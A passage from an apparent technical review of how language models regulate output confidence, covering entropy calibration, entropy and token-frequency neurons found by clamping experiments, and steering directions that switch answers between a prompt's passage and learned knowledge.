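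They then measured base models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. Entropy rose as the models wrote, while log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. The gap between entropy and log loss shrank as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. At these rates, a model 100 times larger would have a gap about 20% smaller on prose and 75% smaller on code. The match with the toy model is encouraging but rests on only three datasets.

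Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy but raises the log loss, because the model gives less probability to much of what people write. Cao and colleagues prove that a model can in principle avoid this trade-off by adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how much entropy would follow it. They consider their procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

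Entropy calibration concerns averages over many texts, so it cannot show whether a particular answer is right. It does affect error detection in long responses, because if entropy rises with position, an entropy threshold that works near the start may flag too many tokens near the end.

### How post-training changes entropy

Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, like lowering the temperature, reduced entropy and raised log loss on human text. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy instead of too much.

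Reinforcement learning can move entropy in either direction. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculated the effect of raising the logit of one token by a small amount ε. If the token has probability p and the distribution has entropy H in nats, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −ε p (H + ln p)

Slightly raising a token's logit lowers the entropy H if the token's probability p is greater than e^(−H), and raises it if p is smaller. For the distribution (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), H is 0.394 nats and e^(−H) is 0.67. Raising the first token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.04 bits, while raising one of the others by the same amount increases it by about 0.02 bits.

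The formula helps to explain why entropy can collapse during training. If the rewarded responses consist mostly of tokens that were already likely, each update makes the model more certain. In GRPO, a common training method, an update also changes the logits of the other tokens, so the effect on entropy depends on whether the token's value of p(H + ln p) is above the average for that distribution. These effects cancel on average if rewards are unrelated to this value.

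In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672 (apparently in nats, so 0.97 bits). The high-entropy tokens were often words that begin a new step, such as "however", "suppose" and "because", while word endings and parts of formulas had low entropy. High entropy at such a word usually doesn't indicate a mistake, because several next steps may be reasonable. Accuracy fell when the researchers lowered the temperature only at high-entropy tokens.

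They then trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning. More than 86% of the positions in the top 20% for entropy were the same before and after training. Entropy increased most where it was already high and changed little elsewhere. Their method included a change designed to prevent entropy collapse, so other training methods could have the opposite effect.

A threshold set before post-training can therefore fail afterwards, even if entropy still ranks the answers equally well. Suppose a program flags answers above 1 bit, and wrong answers typically have 1.5 bits. If further training halves every entropy, wrong answers will typically have 0.75 bits and the program will miss them, although the AUROC will be unchanged. Thresholds may also fail on new subjects. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) set its thresholds on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions and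 warns that they won't transfer directly to other mixtures. For questions about citations, the relationship between entropy and correctness reversed.

Training a model to admit ignorance creates another problem. "I don't know" is often a confident prediction, so its entropy can be as low as that of a correct answer. Kazei found the same pattern in the refusals of Qwen3-1.7B. A detector that uses only entropy can't tell a refusal from a correct answer, although a program could easily do so by reading the text.

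### Estimates from partial probabilities

These methods need the model's token probabilities, which many companies restrict. When Toney-Wails and Wails ran their tests, the interfaces for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The researchers treated all the other tokens as one, which can only lower the calculated entropy. If the top 20 tokens have 95% of the probability and the other 5% is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, the estimate is 0.78 bits too low. The error is small when the top few tokens have nearly all the probability.

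The probabilities that an interface reports may also differ from those it uses to sample. DeepSeek answered "4" to all ten die prompts, although the reported probability of its answer averaged only 0.3 for the plain prompt and 0.59 for the fair one. If those were the true sampling probabilities, ten identical answers would occur less than once in 2,000 attempts. Some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, provide no token probabilities, so *Why Don't You Know?* could test them only with measures based on their written answers.

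## Clamping the neurons that regulate confidence

Comparing a model's output entropy with the correctness of its answers shows how well its confidence matches its accuracy, but not which parts of the network control that confidence. Clamping experiments on small models have traced part of this control to a few neurons at the end of the network. These neurons flatten or sharpen the whole output distribution and rarely change the top token.

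### Large weights, little direct effect

Katz and Belinkov (2023) came across such neurons in *VISIT*, while building a tool that draws a forward pass as a graph. They ran GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons in each, on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron ranked among the layer's 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors, but the logit lens mapped the vectors to unusually even distributions over tokens. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream, but did not test this by clamping them.

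The long vectors are puzzling because GPT-2's training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A neuron with large weights should therefore do something useful enough to offset the penalty. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore examined the neurons with the largest weights in a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium. Most were uninteresting. The exception was neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer, which had the 15th-largest weights in the model and the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the neuron appeared to do almost nothing.

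Gurnee and colleagues proposed that confidence-regulating neurons work through the final layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from the residual stream vector and then divides the result by a number proportional to its length. A neuron that makes the vector longer therefore shrinks the parts that determine the logits.

Suppose a residual stream vector has a length of 3 and produces logits of 4, 2 and 0. A neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding ignores. The total length is now √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the normalised vector contains three-fifths as much of the original. The logits become 2.4, 1.2 and 0. Their order stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.08 bits, the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.67.

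To test the idea, Gurnee and colleagues clamped neuron 945 to a series of increasing values and did the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values of neuron 945 greatly increased the normalisation's divisor and the average entropy, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. They also found a neuron in layer 22 whose output vector is nearly opposite to neuron 945's (a cosine similarity of −0.886). Raising that neuron's activation reduced both the divisor and the entropy.

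Gurnee and colleagues warn that clamping a neuron to chosen values doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the activation of neuron 945 lowered the entropy, which the simple account doesn't predict. One possible reason involves the opposing neuron. If the stream already contains a component of −4 along neuron 945's direction, adding 4 cancels it, and the stream's length falls from 5 to 3 instead of rising.

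### Total and direct effects

Stolfo and colleagues set out to test the mechanism at the activations that neurons reach on real text. They first selected candidates in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. For a neuron with output vector w, they calculated

LogitVar(w) = Varₜ [ (uₜ · w) / (‖uₜ‖ ‖w‖) ]

where uₜ is the unembedding's vector for token t and the variance runs over the whole vocabulary. The quantity in brackets is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output and the token's vector. A low variance means that the neuron pushes all logits by similar amounts. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that combined low variance with large weights, and chose six: numbers 584, 1611, 2123, 2378, 2870 and 2910 in layer 11.

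They then mean-clamped each neuron in two ways. One let the normalisation respond to the change, and the other held its divisor at the value from the ordinary run. If x is the original stream vector and x′ the vector after clamping, with standard deviations σ and σ′, the two measures are

Total effect = average of |L(x′, σ′) − L(x, σ)|

Direct effect = average of |L(x′, σ) − L(x, σ)|

where L(x, s) is the surprisal of the actual next token when the final normalisation divides by s. The fraction of a neuron's effect that depends on the normalisation is then 1 − (direct effect / total effect).

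The table applies both versions to the example above, assuming that the neuron's average activation is zero. Entropy and surprisal are in bits.

| Run | Length used for division | Logits | Entropy | Surprisal if the first token comes next | Surprisal if the third token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 2.4, 1.2, 0 | 1.08 | 0.48 | 3.94 |
| Clamped | 3 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 5.98 |
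| Clamped, divisor frozen | 5 | 2.4, 1.2, 0 | 1.08 | 0.48 | 3.94 |

The clamp changes the surprisal by 0.27 bits if the first token comes next and by 2.04 bits if the third does. It changes nothing when the normalisation divisor is frozen, so it has no direct effect and acts only through the normalisation.

The experiment used 25,600 tokens of web text and compared the six candidates with 100 random neurons from the same layer. The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons but differed substantially for the six candidates. For some candidates, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Across the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, about 80% of the effect depended on the normalisation.

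Both measures average absolute changes, so they show how much a neuron affects the predictions but not whether it improves them. A neuron that lowered surprisal by 0.1 bits on half the tokens and raised it by 0.1 bits on the other half would have a total effect of 0.1 bits and no effect on the average loss.

### The unembedding's near-null space

This mechanism requires directions in the residual stream that the unembedding maps to almost zero. Stolfo and colleagues looked for them with a singular value decomposition of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix. This gives 768 perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies a vector along it. The values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th direction. The last dozen directions form a near-null space, in which even a long vector hardly changes any logit.

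The existence of this space is surprising because GPT-2 Small has only 768 dimensions to score 50,257 tokens, yet training has left about a dozen of them nearly unused for scoring.

The fraction of a neuron's output vector that lies in the near-null space is

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

where the columns of V₀ are the directions that span the space. A random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.13. The output vectors of all six entropy neurons lie almost entirely within the space. Across the last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ were also those whose effects depended most on the normalisation. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because ρ comes from the weights alone while the effects come from clamping.

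The same relationship appeared in Llama 2 7B, where Stolfo and colleagues took the last 40 of 4,096 directions as the near-null space. When they mean-clamped the model's last-layer neurons one at a time over 4,000 tokens, the entropy neurons stood out because clamping them changed the entropy but seldom changed the top token. The average effect of clamping one neuron was small, at most a few hundredths of a unit of entropy.

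### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should have no effect in a model whose divisor never changes. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. While fine-tuning each model, they replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average in one normalisation step after another. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies for just as long with the normalisation intact.

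Baroni and colleagues identified the same three strongest entropy neurons in the original, control and altered versions of GPT-2 Medium. They mean-clamped each one on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. In the original, clamping any of them raised the average loss, so these neurons improve the model's predictions. In the altered model, clamping them had no effect. The effect was also much weaker in the control, which Baroni and colleagues attribute to their fine-tuning settings. Fine-tuning alone therefore accounts for some of the loss of function.

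The altered model was more confident than the original. Its average entropy was 2.53, down from 2.86 (apparently in nats, so 3.65 and 4.13 bits), and its calibration was worse. This fits the idea that entropy neurons restrain confidence, but Baroni and colleagues consider the change too large to be due to these neurons alone. With a fixed divisor, every attention block and MLP also receives inputs that vary more in size.

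The altered GPT-2 Medium predicted web text only slightly worse than the control, with a loss 0.04 bits per token higher. Either regulating confidence through the normalisation improves the average prediction only a little, or other parts of the network came to regulate confidence during fine-tuning.

The work also shows why earlier methods could miss entropy neurons. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, estimates a component's effect on the logits while treating the divisor as fixed, so it would assign a pure entropy neuron an effect of zero. The shortcut is also inaccurate for other components. Baroni and colleagues found that its average error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small was 49% of the average true effect.

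### Repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues next found that entropy neurons are especially active in repeated text. They built 100 sequences (500 according to an appendix), each consisting of 100 tokens of web text followed by a copy of those tokens. A model that detects the repetition can predict the second copy by looking up what came next in the first. GPT-2 Small's entropy and loss both fell sharply in the second copy.

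The activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially between the two copies, and entropy neurons as a group changed more than any other neurons in the last layer. This contradicts Katz and Belinkov's guess that entropy neurons merely add a constant, in which case their activations would stay the same.

To measure the entropy neurons' influence, Stolfo and colleagues used range clamping. During the second copy, they reset a neuron's activation to its average from the first copy whenever it rose above that average. Clamping neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. Clamping neurons 584 and 2123 raised the entropy slightly, so not all entropy neurons increase entropy.

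The 70% reduction is relative to an entropy that is already low. For example, a fall from 0.5 to 0.15 bits would be a 70% reduction, but only 0.35 bits. The 70% figure is also the largest reduction at any point in the copy, not the average.

Text that repeats 100 tokens exactly is unusual, so the researchers also collected 1,000 passages in which a phrase of six tokens occurs twice. Clamping neuron 2378 still had the largest effect, but it reduced the entropy by at most 20% in these passages. Another neuron, 2870, was strongly active only during the first few tokens of a repetition, where it raised the entropy. Copying is riskiest at this point because the text may not be repeating the earlier phrase. If a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later has "Mr." again, the next word may well be a different name.

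### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text. If the text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head at the second A attends to the earlier B and raises the model's probability for B as the next token. To find out whether these heads drive the entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues switched off the three strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Small, two in layer 5 and one in layer 6.

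They did this by clamping each head's attention pattern so that all its weight fell on the first token of the text. Attention heads often attend to this token when they are inactive. Gurnee and colleagues had found that, for the median head in their GPT-2 Medium, the vector copied from the first token was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. The clamp therefore removes most of the head's output while giving it an attention pattern that can occur on ordinary text.

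| Intervention during the second copy | Average activation of neuron 2378 |
|---|---|
| None | About 9 |
| Head 1 of layer 5 attends only to the first token | About 4 |
| Either of the other two induction heads attends only to the first token | Little change |
| All three attend only to the first token | Close to its level in the first copy |
| Head 1 of layer 5 outputs its average for the second copy | About 8 |

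Some other heads in the same layers also attended mostly to the first token but did not detect repetition. Switching them off made little difference, so the neuron's response depends on the induction heads in particular.

An induction head's output varies with the token it copies, and it may also contain a component that stays constant whenever text is repeating. The last row of the table shows the result of replacing that output with its average, which removes the variation but keeps any constant component. The neuron's activation stayed near 8, so most of its response seems to come from a general signal that text is repeating.

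That signal is not sufficient. Adding the same average output during the first copy, where nothing repeats, had little effect on the neurons. The path from the heads to neuron 2378 also appears indirect. The heads' output tends to push the neuron's activation down, while the strongest direct contributions come from the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and an attention head in layer 11. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these later components combine the induction heads' signal with other evidence of repetition, but they did not test this.

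### A hedge against confident errors

Stolfo and colleagues interpret neuron 2378 as a hedge. They range-clamped it on ordinary text and compared the loss on each token before and after. The neuron had been raising the loss slightly where the model was right and preventing a much larger loss where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", as in "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern.

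The earlier table shows this asymmetry. The neuron raises surprisal by 0.27 bits when the first token comes next and lowers it by 2.04 bits when the third does. Any rise in temperature has a similar effect, because surprisal grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. The asymmetry alone is therefore not evidence that the neuron detects errors.

Whether hedging lowers the loss depends on how accurate the unhedged prediction would have been. Without the neuron, the three tokens have probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If they occur at those rates, hedging raises the average loss by 0.10 bits. If they occur at the hedged rates of 0.72, 0.22 and 0.07, hedging lowers the average loss by 0.13 bits. An entropy-raising neuron is therefore useful only where the rest of the network is overconfident, which is consistent with Baroni and colleagues' finding that clamping such neurons increased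 the loss.

The neuron might be active in the duplicated sequences because the model was trained on ordinary text, where a repeated phrase can end differently the second time, so lower confidence can help. The neuron was never useful in the duplicated sequences. The second copy always matched the first, so lowering the model's confidence could only make its correct predictions worse.

### Token frequency neurons

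A model can also become less confident by shifting its prediction toward the frequency of each token in the training data. Stolfo and colleagues studied this in Pythia 410M, whose public training data let them count the tokens. They found that the model's prediction tended to be close to the token frequencies when its entropy was high, with a correlation of −0.63 between entropy and the KL divergence from those frequencies to the prediction.

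They looked for neurons that control this distance directly. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average, which gives a vector v with one number per token. Adding v to the logits favours common tokens, and subtracting it favours rare ones. They then mean-clamped each last-layer neuron and measured its total effect as before. For the direct effect, they adjusted the logits after the clamp:

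l̃ = l′ + ((l·v − l′·v) / ‖v‖²) v

Here l is the original logits and l′ is the logits after clamping. The adjustment restores the original projection onto v, so any remaining effect must come from other changes. For a few neurons, restoring the projection removed much of the effect. Stolfo and colleagues call these token frequency neurons and examined five of them in detail.

Raising the activation of neuron 417, one of the five, moves the prediction closer to the token frequencies. Its output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect from such a neuron. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants, so moving towards the frequencies means lowering the probability of common tokens.

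Suppose that three tokens have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model predicts 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The prediction ranks the tokens correctly but exaggerates the differences between them. When the neuron subtracts v from the logits, the prediction matches the frequencies, and its entropy rises from 0.86 to 1.30 bits. The neuron has made the model less confident by suppressing the most common token.

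The effect can reverse in other contexts, since a shift along v, unlike a change of temperature, can move entropy in either direction. On duplicated sequences, range-clamping neuron 417 and two of the other token frequency neurons raised the entropy, so their activity had been making the model more confident. This is possibly because the token to copy is often rarer than its competitors, in which case promoting rare tokens strengthens the correct prediction.

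Later work has focused on rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) used mean clamping at successive stages of Pythia's training and found that a small group of last-layer neurons gradually becomes important for predicting rare tokens. Some of these neurons promote rare tokens and others suppress them. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) extended the method to several sizes of Pythia and GPT-2. It excluded the rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently, so its results may not apply to them.

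### Larger and post-trained models

Stolfo and colleagues found that the normalisation accounted for about 80% of the strongest entropy neurons' effects in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. In Pythia and Gemma 2B, most of the effect comes through the logits directly, so it is less accurate to describe these neurons as only rescaling the logits.

Differences in training may be part of the reason. Dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, encourages a network to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values in its unembedding, especially among the last ten or so, which gives it a more pronounced near-null space. They did not test whether it also had stronger entropy neurons.

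The mechanism also appears in sparse autoencoder features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined an autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. A few of its features lay largely in the near-null space, and removing some of them changed the output entropy far more than removing random features did. One had a particularly large effect, apparently through the normalisation. Others in the near-null space had almost no effect, so a direction's position there is not enough to show that it regulates confidence.

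Instruction tuning often makes models more confident, but Du, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that entropy neurons cannot explain this change. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. In each version, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. Between eight and ten of these were the same before and after post-training, and their weights had barely changed.

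That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison covered the neurons' weights, but a neuron's effect also depends on its activation. Post-training could change earlier layers so that the same entropy neuron is active less often, which would make the model more confident without altering the neuron's output vector. Mean-clamping the shared neurons in both versions and comparing the changes in entropy would test this. (*Context Copying Modulation*, also from 2025, clamps entropy neurons in further models, under prompts that contradict what the model has learned.)

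All of these clamping experiments used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, mostly from 2019 to 2024. Stolfo and colleagues clamped neurons only in the last layer, because no further layers process those neurons' output, which makes their effects easier to separate. Earlier layers may regulate confidence in other ways. The experiments measured next-token prediction on ordinary text, so it is unclear how much entropy neurons affect a model's confidence in its answers to questions or in long chains of reasoning.

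*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) suggests that confidence may be harder to trace in a post-trained 80-layer model. It grouped the model's activations at layer 21 by the entropy of the coming prediction and averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve, so the layer contained information about how uncertain the output would be. But steering the activations towards different points on the curve barely changed the output entropy. Steering along a similar curve for the surprisal of the incoming token did affect output entropy.

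## Clamping when the prompt contradicts learned knowledge

Stolfo and colleagues found that some entropy neurons make a model less confident while a text is repeating. If this lower confidence reduces copying, clamping the neurons should make the model more likely to give the answer in the prompt. A knowledge conflict can test this, because the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, so the copied and remembered answers differ.

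### The repeated false statement

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, ran this test on five models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B. They first recorded how each model completed a statement such as "Paris is the capital of". They then chose three answers of the same kind to which the model gave very low probability, and put each into a false statement before the same words:

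"Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of"

The model always generated its most likely token, so chance played no part in the answer. "Italy" counted as following the prompt, "France" as following learned knowledge, and anything else, such as "Spain", as neither.

The last category also includes some answers that come from training. Llama 3 8B originally completed "Harney County has its capital city in" with "Oregon". After a false statement that named Taiwan, it answered "Burns", which is the county seat. "Burns" counted as neither because it did not match the model's original answer.

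### Clamping entropy neurons

Tighidet and colleagues selected last-layer neurons that push all logits by similar amounts and write mostly into the unembedding's near-null space. They did not require large weights, because neurons with these properties have relatively small weights in Llama 3 8B. In Phi-1.5 they chose 12 of 8,192 neurons, or 0.15%. The paper's table correctly gives this share as 1.5 per thousand, but the main text gives it as 1.5%.

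They mean-clamped all the selected neurons at once, using averages over the conflict prompts. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of other neurons, each the same size as the selected set. They used three measures:

- The global transition score is the share of all answers that change source.
- The conversion ratio for a source is the share of answers from elsewhere that switch to it.
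- The transition score from one source to another is the share of answers from the first that move to the second.

The table gives the transition scores to the prompt's answer, with the average for the random sets in brackets, and the global score. All figures are percentages.

| Model | From neither to the prompt | From learned knowledge to the prompt | All answers that changed source |
|---|---|---|---|
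| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) | 0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) | 0.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.5 |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. The second column supports this in four of the five models, where clamping these neurons switched several times as many answers to the one given in the prompt as clamping random neurons did. For example, when the prompt said that Kentucky's official language was Japanese, Phi-1.5 answered "English" before the clamp and "Japanese" after it.

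The third column tests more directly whether the neurons favour learned knowledge over the prompt, and its results are mixed. In GPT-2, Llama and Pythia, fewer answers switched from learned knowledge to the prompt than with random neurons. Mistral showed the opposite pattern, with more switches from learned knowledge and none from answers that matched neither source. Pooling the two groups in the conversion ratio hides these differences, and the ratio can be high even if no learned answer switches.

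The number of answers involved is also small. The global score for Phi-1.5 implies that about one answer in six followed neither source, so the 2.5% of these that switched were about 0.4% of all answers. In Llama, fewer than 3% of answers followed neither source, so the 6.2% of these that switched were less than 0.2% of all answers. The global scores for Phi-1.5, GPT-2 and Llama still exceeded those of at least 98% of the random sets. For Pythia and Mistral, the figures were lower, at 92.5% and 91%.

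The experiment may have missed a larger effect because it recorded only the most likely answer. A neuron that only rescales the logits can never change that answer, so the switches must come from the neurons' other effects, probably where two answers were almost tied. Recording the gap between the logits of "Italy" and "France" would be more informative. If the neurons suppress copying, clamping them should usually raise the logit of "Italy" relative to that of "France", whichever answer was ahead. If they only regulate confidence, clamping them should widen or narrow the gap without favouring either the prompt or learned knowledge.

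Second, every prompt in the reference set repeats a phrase, so the averages may have preserved much of the activity that repetition causes. Averages over text without repetition would remove that activity.

The choice of value matters greatly in some models. When Tighidet and colleagues set each neuron in Llama to three standard deviations above its mean (or to its highest observed value, if lower), 99.5% of answers changed source instead of 0.5%. In GPT-2, the figure was 0.3% when they used each neuron's mean, 0.2% with its median and 93.8% with its most common value. These totals include changes to "neither", so they could reflect broken answers as well as copying.

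The role of these neurons in confidence is better supported. *INTRYGUE* (2026) mean-clamped the five strongest induction heads, which continue repeated text, and found that entropy neurons became less active. Mean-clamping the 30 strongest entropy neurons also lowered output entropy on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, while clamping 50 random neurons barely changed it. This extends the earlier findings to question answering, but lower entropy doesn't show that the model switched between using the prompt and using learned knowledge.

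### Learning a direction for context or memory

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the part of the network that represents whether to answer from the prompt or from learned knowledge. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same passage and question but opposite instructions, one to use only the passage and the other to ignore it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 2,048 examples so that it followed both instructions reliably.

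Their measure, pair accuracy, counts a pair as correct only if the model gives the passage's answer under one instruction and the true answer under the other, so a model that always uses the same source scores zero.

The search had four steps:

1. Copy the attention outputs at the last position from one prompt of a pair into the run on the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in both directions.
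2. Check when the answer itself appears. The passage's answer had low probability until after layer 24, so layers 12 to 16 probably carry the instruction instead of the answer.
3. Learn a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that switches the answer when its value is copied between the two prompts.
4. Remove the instructions from the prompts and clamp the projection onto that direction to a fixed value.

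For the third step, let s and t be the two prompts of a pair, with residual stream vectors hₛ and hₜ at the last position. If u is a unit vector, the altered vector is

h̃ₜ = hₜ + (u·hₛ − u·hₜ)u

The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts u to make the answer to prompt s as likely as possible in the altered run on t.

In the last step, Minder and colleagues replaced u·hₛ with 6 to make the model use the passage and −6 to make it use memory. They chose these values using separate validation examples.

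The fine-tuned model had a pair accuracy of 95% with written instructions and 83% with the clamp and no instructions. Because u was trained to switch this model's answers, it is more surprising that the direction also worked in versions of Llama without the fine-tuning. The ordinary instruct model reached 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The base model scored 0% when given only the passage and question, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of instruction training. With ten worked examples in the prompt, it did better than the clamped fine-tuned model.

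They also measured the projection in ordinary runs with written instructions. The projections for the two instructions differed more in versions of the model that did the task better, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the models use the direction even when it is not clamped, although the correlation is based on only a few versions.

The same procedure found directions in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The clamping values were −5 for the passage and 5 for memory in Mistral, and 150 for the passage and −100 for memory in Gemma. The sign of a learned direction is arbitrary, and suitable values depend on the size of a model's activations.

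The method generally works better when the passage states the answer outright, for example that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, than when it says that 5 = 9 and leaves the model to work out that (5 + 1)/2 is now 5. The direction may therefore control copying from the passage more than reasoning with it.

### Why the effects differ in size

Minder and colleagues could switch the source of most answers from the prompt to learned knowledge and vice versa, while clamping entropy neurons at their means changed the source of at most 1% of answers. The experiments differ in ways that favour the learned direction. Minder and colleagues trained it to affect the choice of source, whereas Tighidet and colleagues selected entropy neurons by their weights. The direction is also halfway through the network, so later layers can still retrieve a different answer. A last-layer neuron acts after that retrieval.

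Attention seems to do most of the retrieval at the last position. To find where the remembered answer enters the computation, Minder and colleagues ran two prompts with different remembered answers and copied activations from the first to the second. Copying the attention outputs of seven layers raised the probability of the first prompt's answer to 86% at layer 27. Copying the MLP outputs of every layer raised it to only 54%. The test examined how the model retrieves an answer from memory, not how it chooses between memory and the prompt, but it makes a small effect from last-layer MLP neurons less surprising.

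Copying from the prompt also depends on later attention layers. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) found two groups of layers in the second half of Qwen3-8B that are necessary and sufficient for copying names and other entities from the prompt. Some MLP neurons may contribute too. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identified a group of seven neurons between layers 23 and 27 that supports copying. The paper tested every subset of the group, but only on prompts where the full group had been shown to be necessary and sufficient.

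Other experiments show attention heads suppressing copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models at successive points in training on sentences like the earlier John and Mary example, where the correct continuation is the name that appears only once. Early in training, the models gave the repeated name a higher probability than the correct one. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model gave the correct name the higher probability in only 32% of prompts.

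Dahiya and Blondin mean-clamped a set of attention heads that copied the repeated name, and this shifted the models' preference towards the correct name. A head that suppresses the repeated name became effective only later in training. Putting its final weights into the early models produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that full training brought. Both names are in the prompt, so this task doesn't test learned facts. The results show that copy suppression can occur in attention heads, but not whether entropy neurons contribute.

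### Simpler ways to find the direction

Researchers later found similar directions without fine-tuning the model first. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran each question with and without a passage that contradicted the model's knowledge. They averaged the activations at the last token for each version and used the difference between the two averages as their direction. They then added a multiple of this vector at one layer instead of clamping the projection.

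The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages. The columns come from separate runs that steered the model towards either the passage or its own learned knowledge.

| Direction | Answers from memory when steered to memory | Answers from the passage when steered to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 49.4% |
| Control from randomly split data | 32.2% | 49.2% |
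| Learned from paired instructions | 53.5% | 52.3% |
| Difference of averages | 56.8% | 55.5% |

The third row gives Lou and colleagues' results from testing the method of Minder and colleagues. Both directions did better than the control, but neither moved the model very far towards the passage.

Lou and colleagues also made directions from passages that supported the model's knowledge or were irrelevant to the question. On one dataset, steering with the original direction raised the share of memory-based answers from 15.9% to 86.5%. The direction from irrelevant passages raised it to 74.0%, and the direction from supporting passages to 72.6%. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from a general difference between having a passage and having none. Lou and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that the original direction also represents the conflict between sources.

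When the prompt did not contradict learned knowledge, steering lowered accuracy to between 81% and 98% on questions that the unsteered model always answered correctly, depending on the dataset and the direction of steering.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, asked whether training a model to follow passages creates a new mechanism or strengthens an existing one. Before further training, they computed a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from the difference between runs where the model followed the passage and runs where it followed memory. Adding this direction raised the share of answers from the passage from 46.7% to 56.9%, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. DPO, a method that trains on preferred and rejected answers, raised the share to 75.9%, so the gain from the direction alone was 35% as large as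 DPO's.

Subtracting the same direction from the DPO-trained model reduced the share of answers that followed the passage to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% for random directions. This is good evidence that DPO relies partly on something already present in the model before DPO training. But the share of answers that did not clearly follow either source also rose, from 27% to 41%, so not all of the drop came from the model answering from memory instead.

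### Copying and recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) argue in *To Copy or Not to Copy* that it is easier to make a model copy an answer from the prompt than recall a learned one. Their steering vector is the average activation for irrelevant passages minus the average for relevant passages, where both contain the same false answer. They had to add 30 times this vector to restore recall, but subtract only 3 times the vector to induce copying. Restoring recall also raised perplexity sharply and worked only at the tokens of the false answer, while copying could be induced from several positions.

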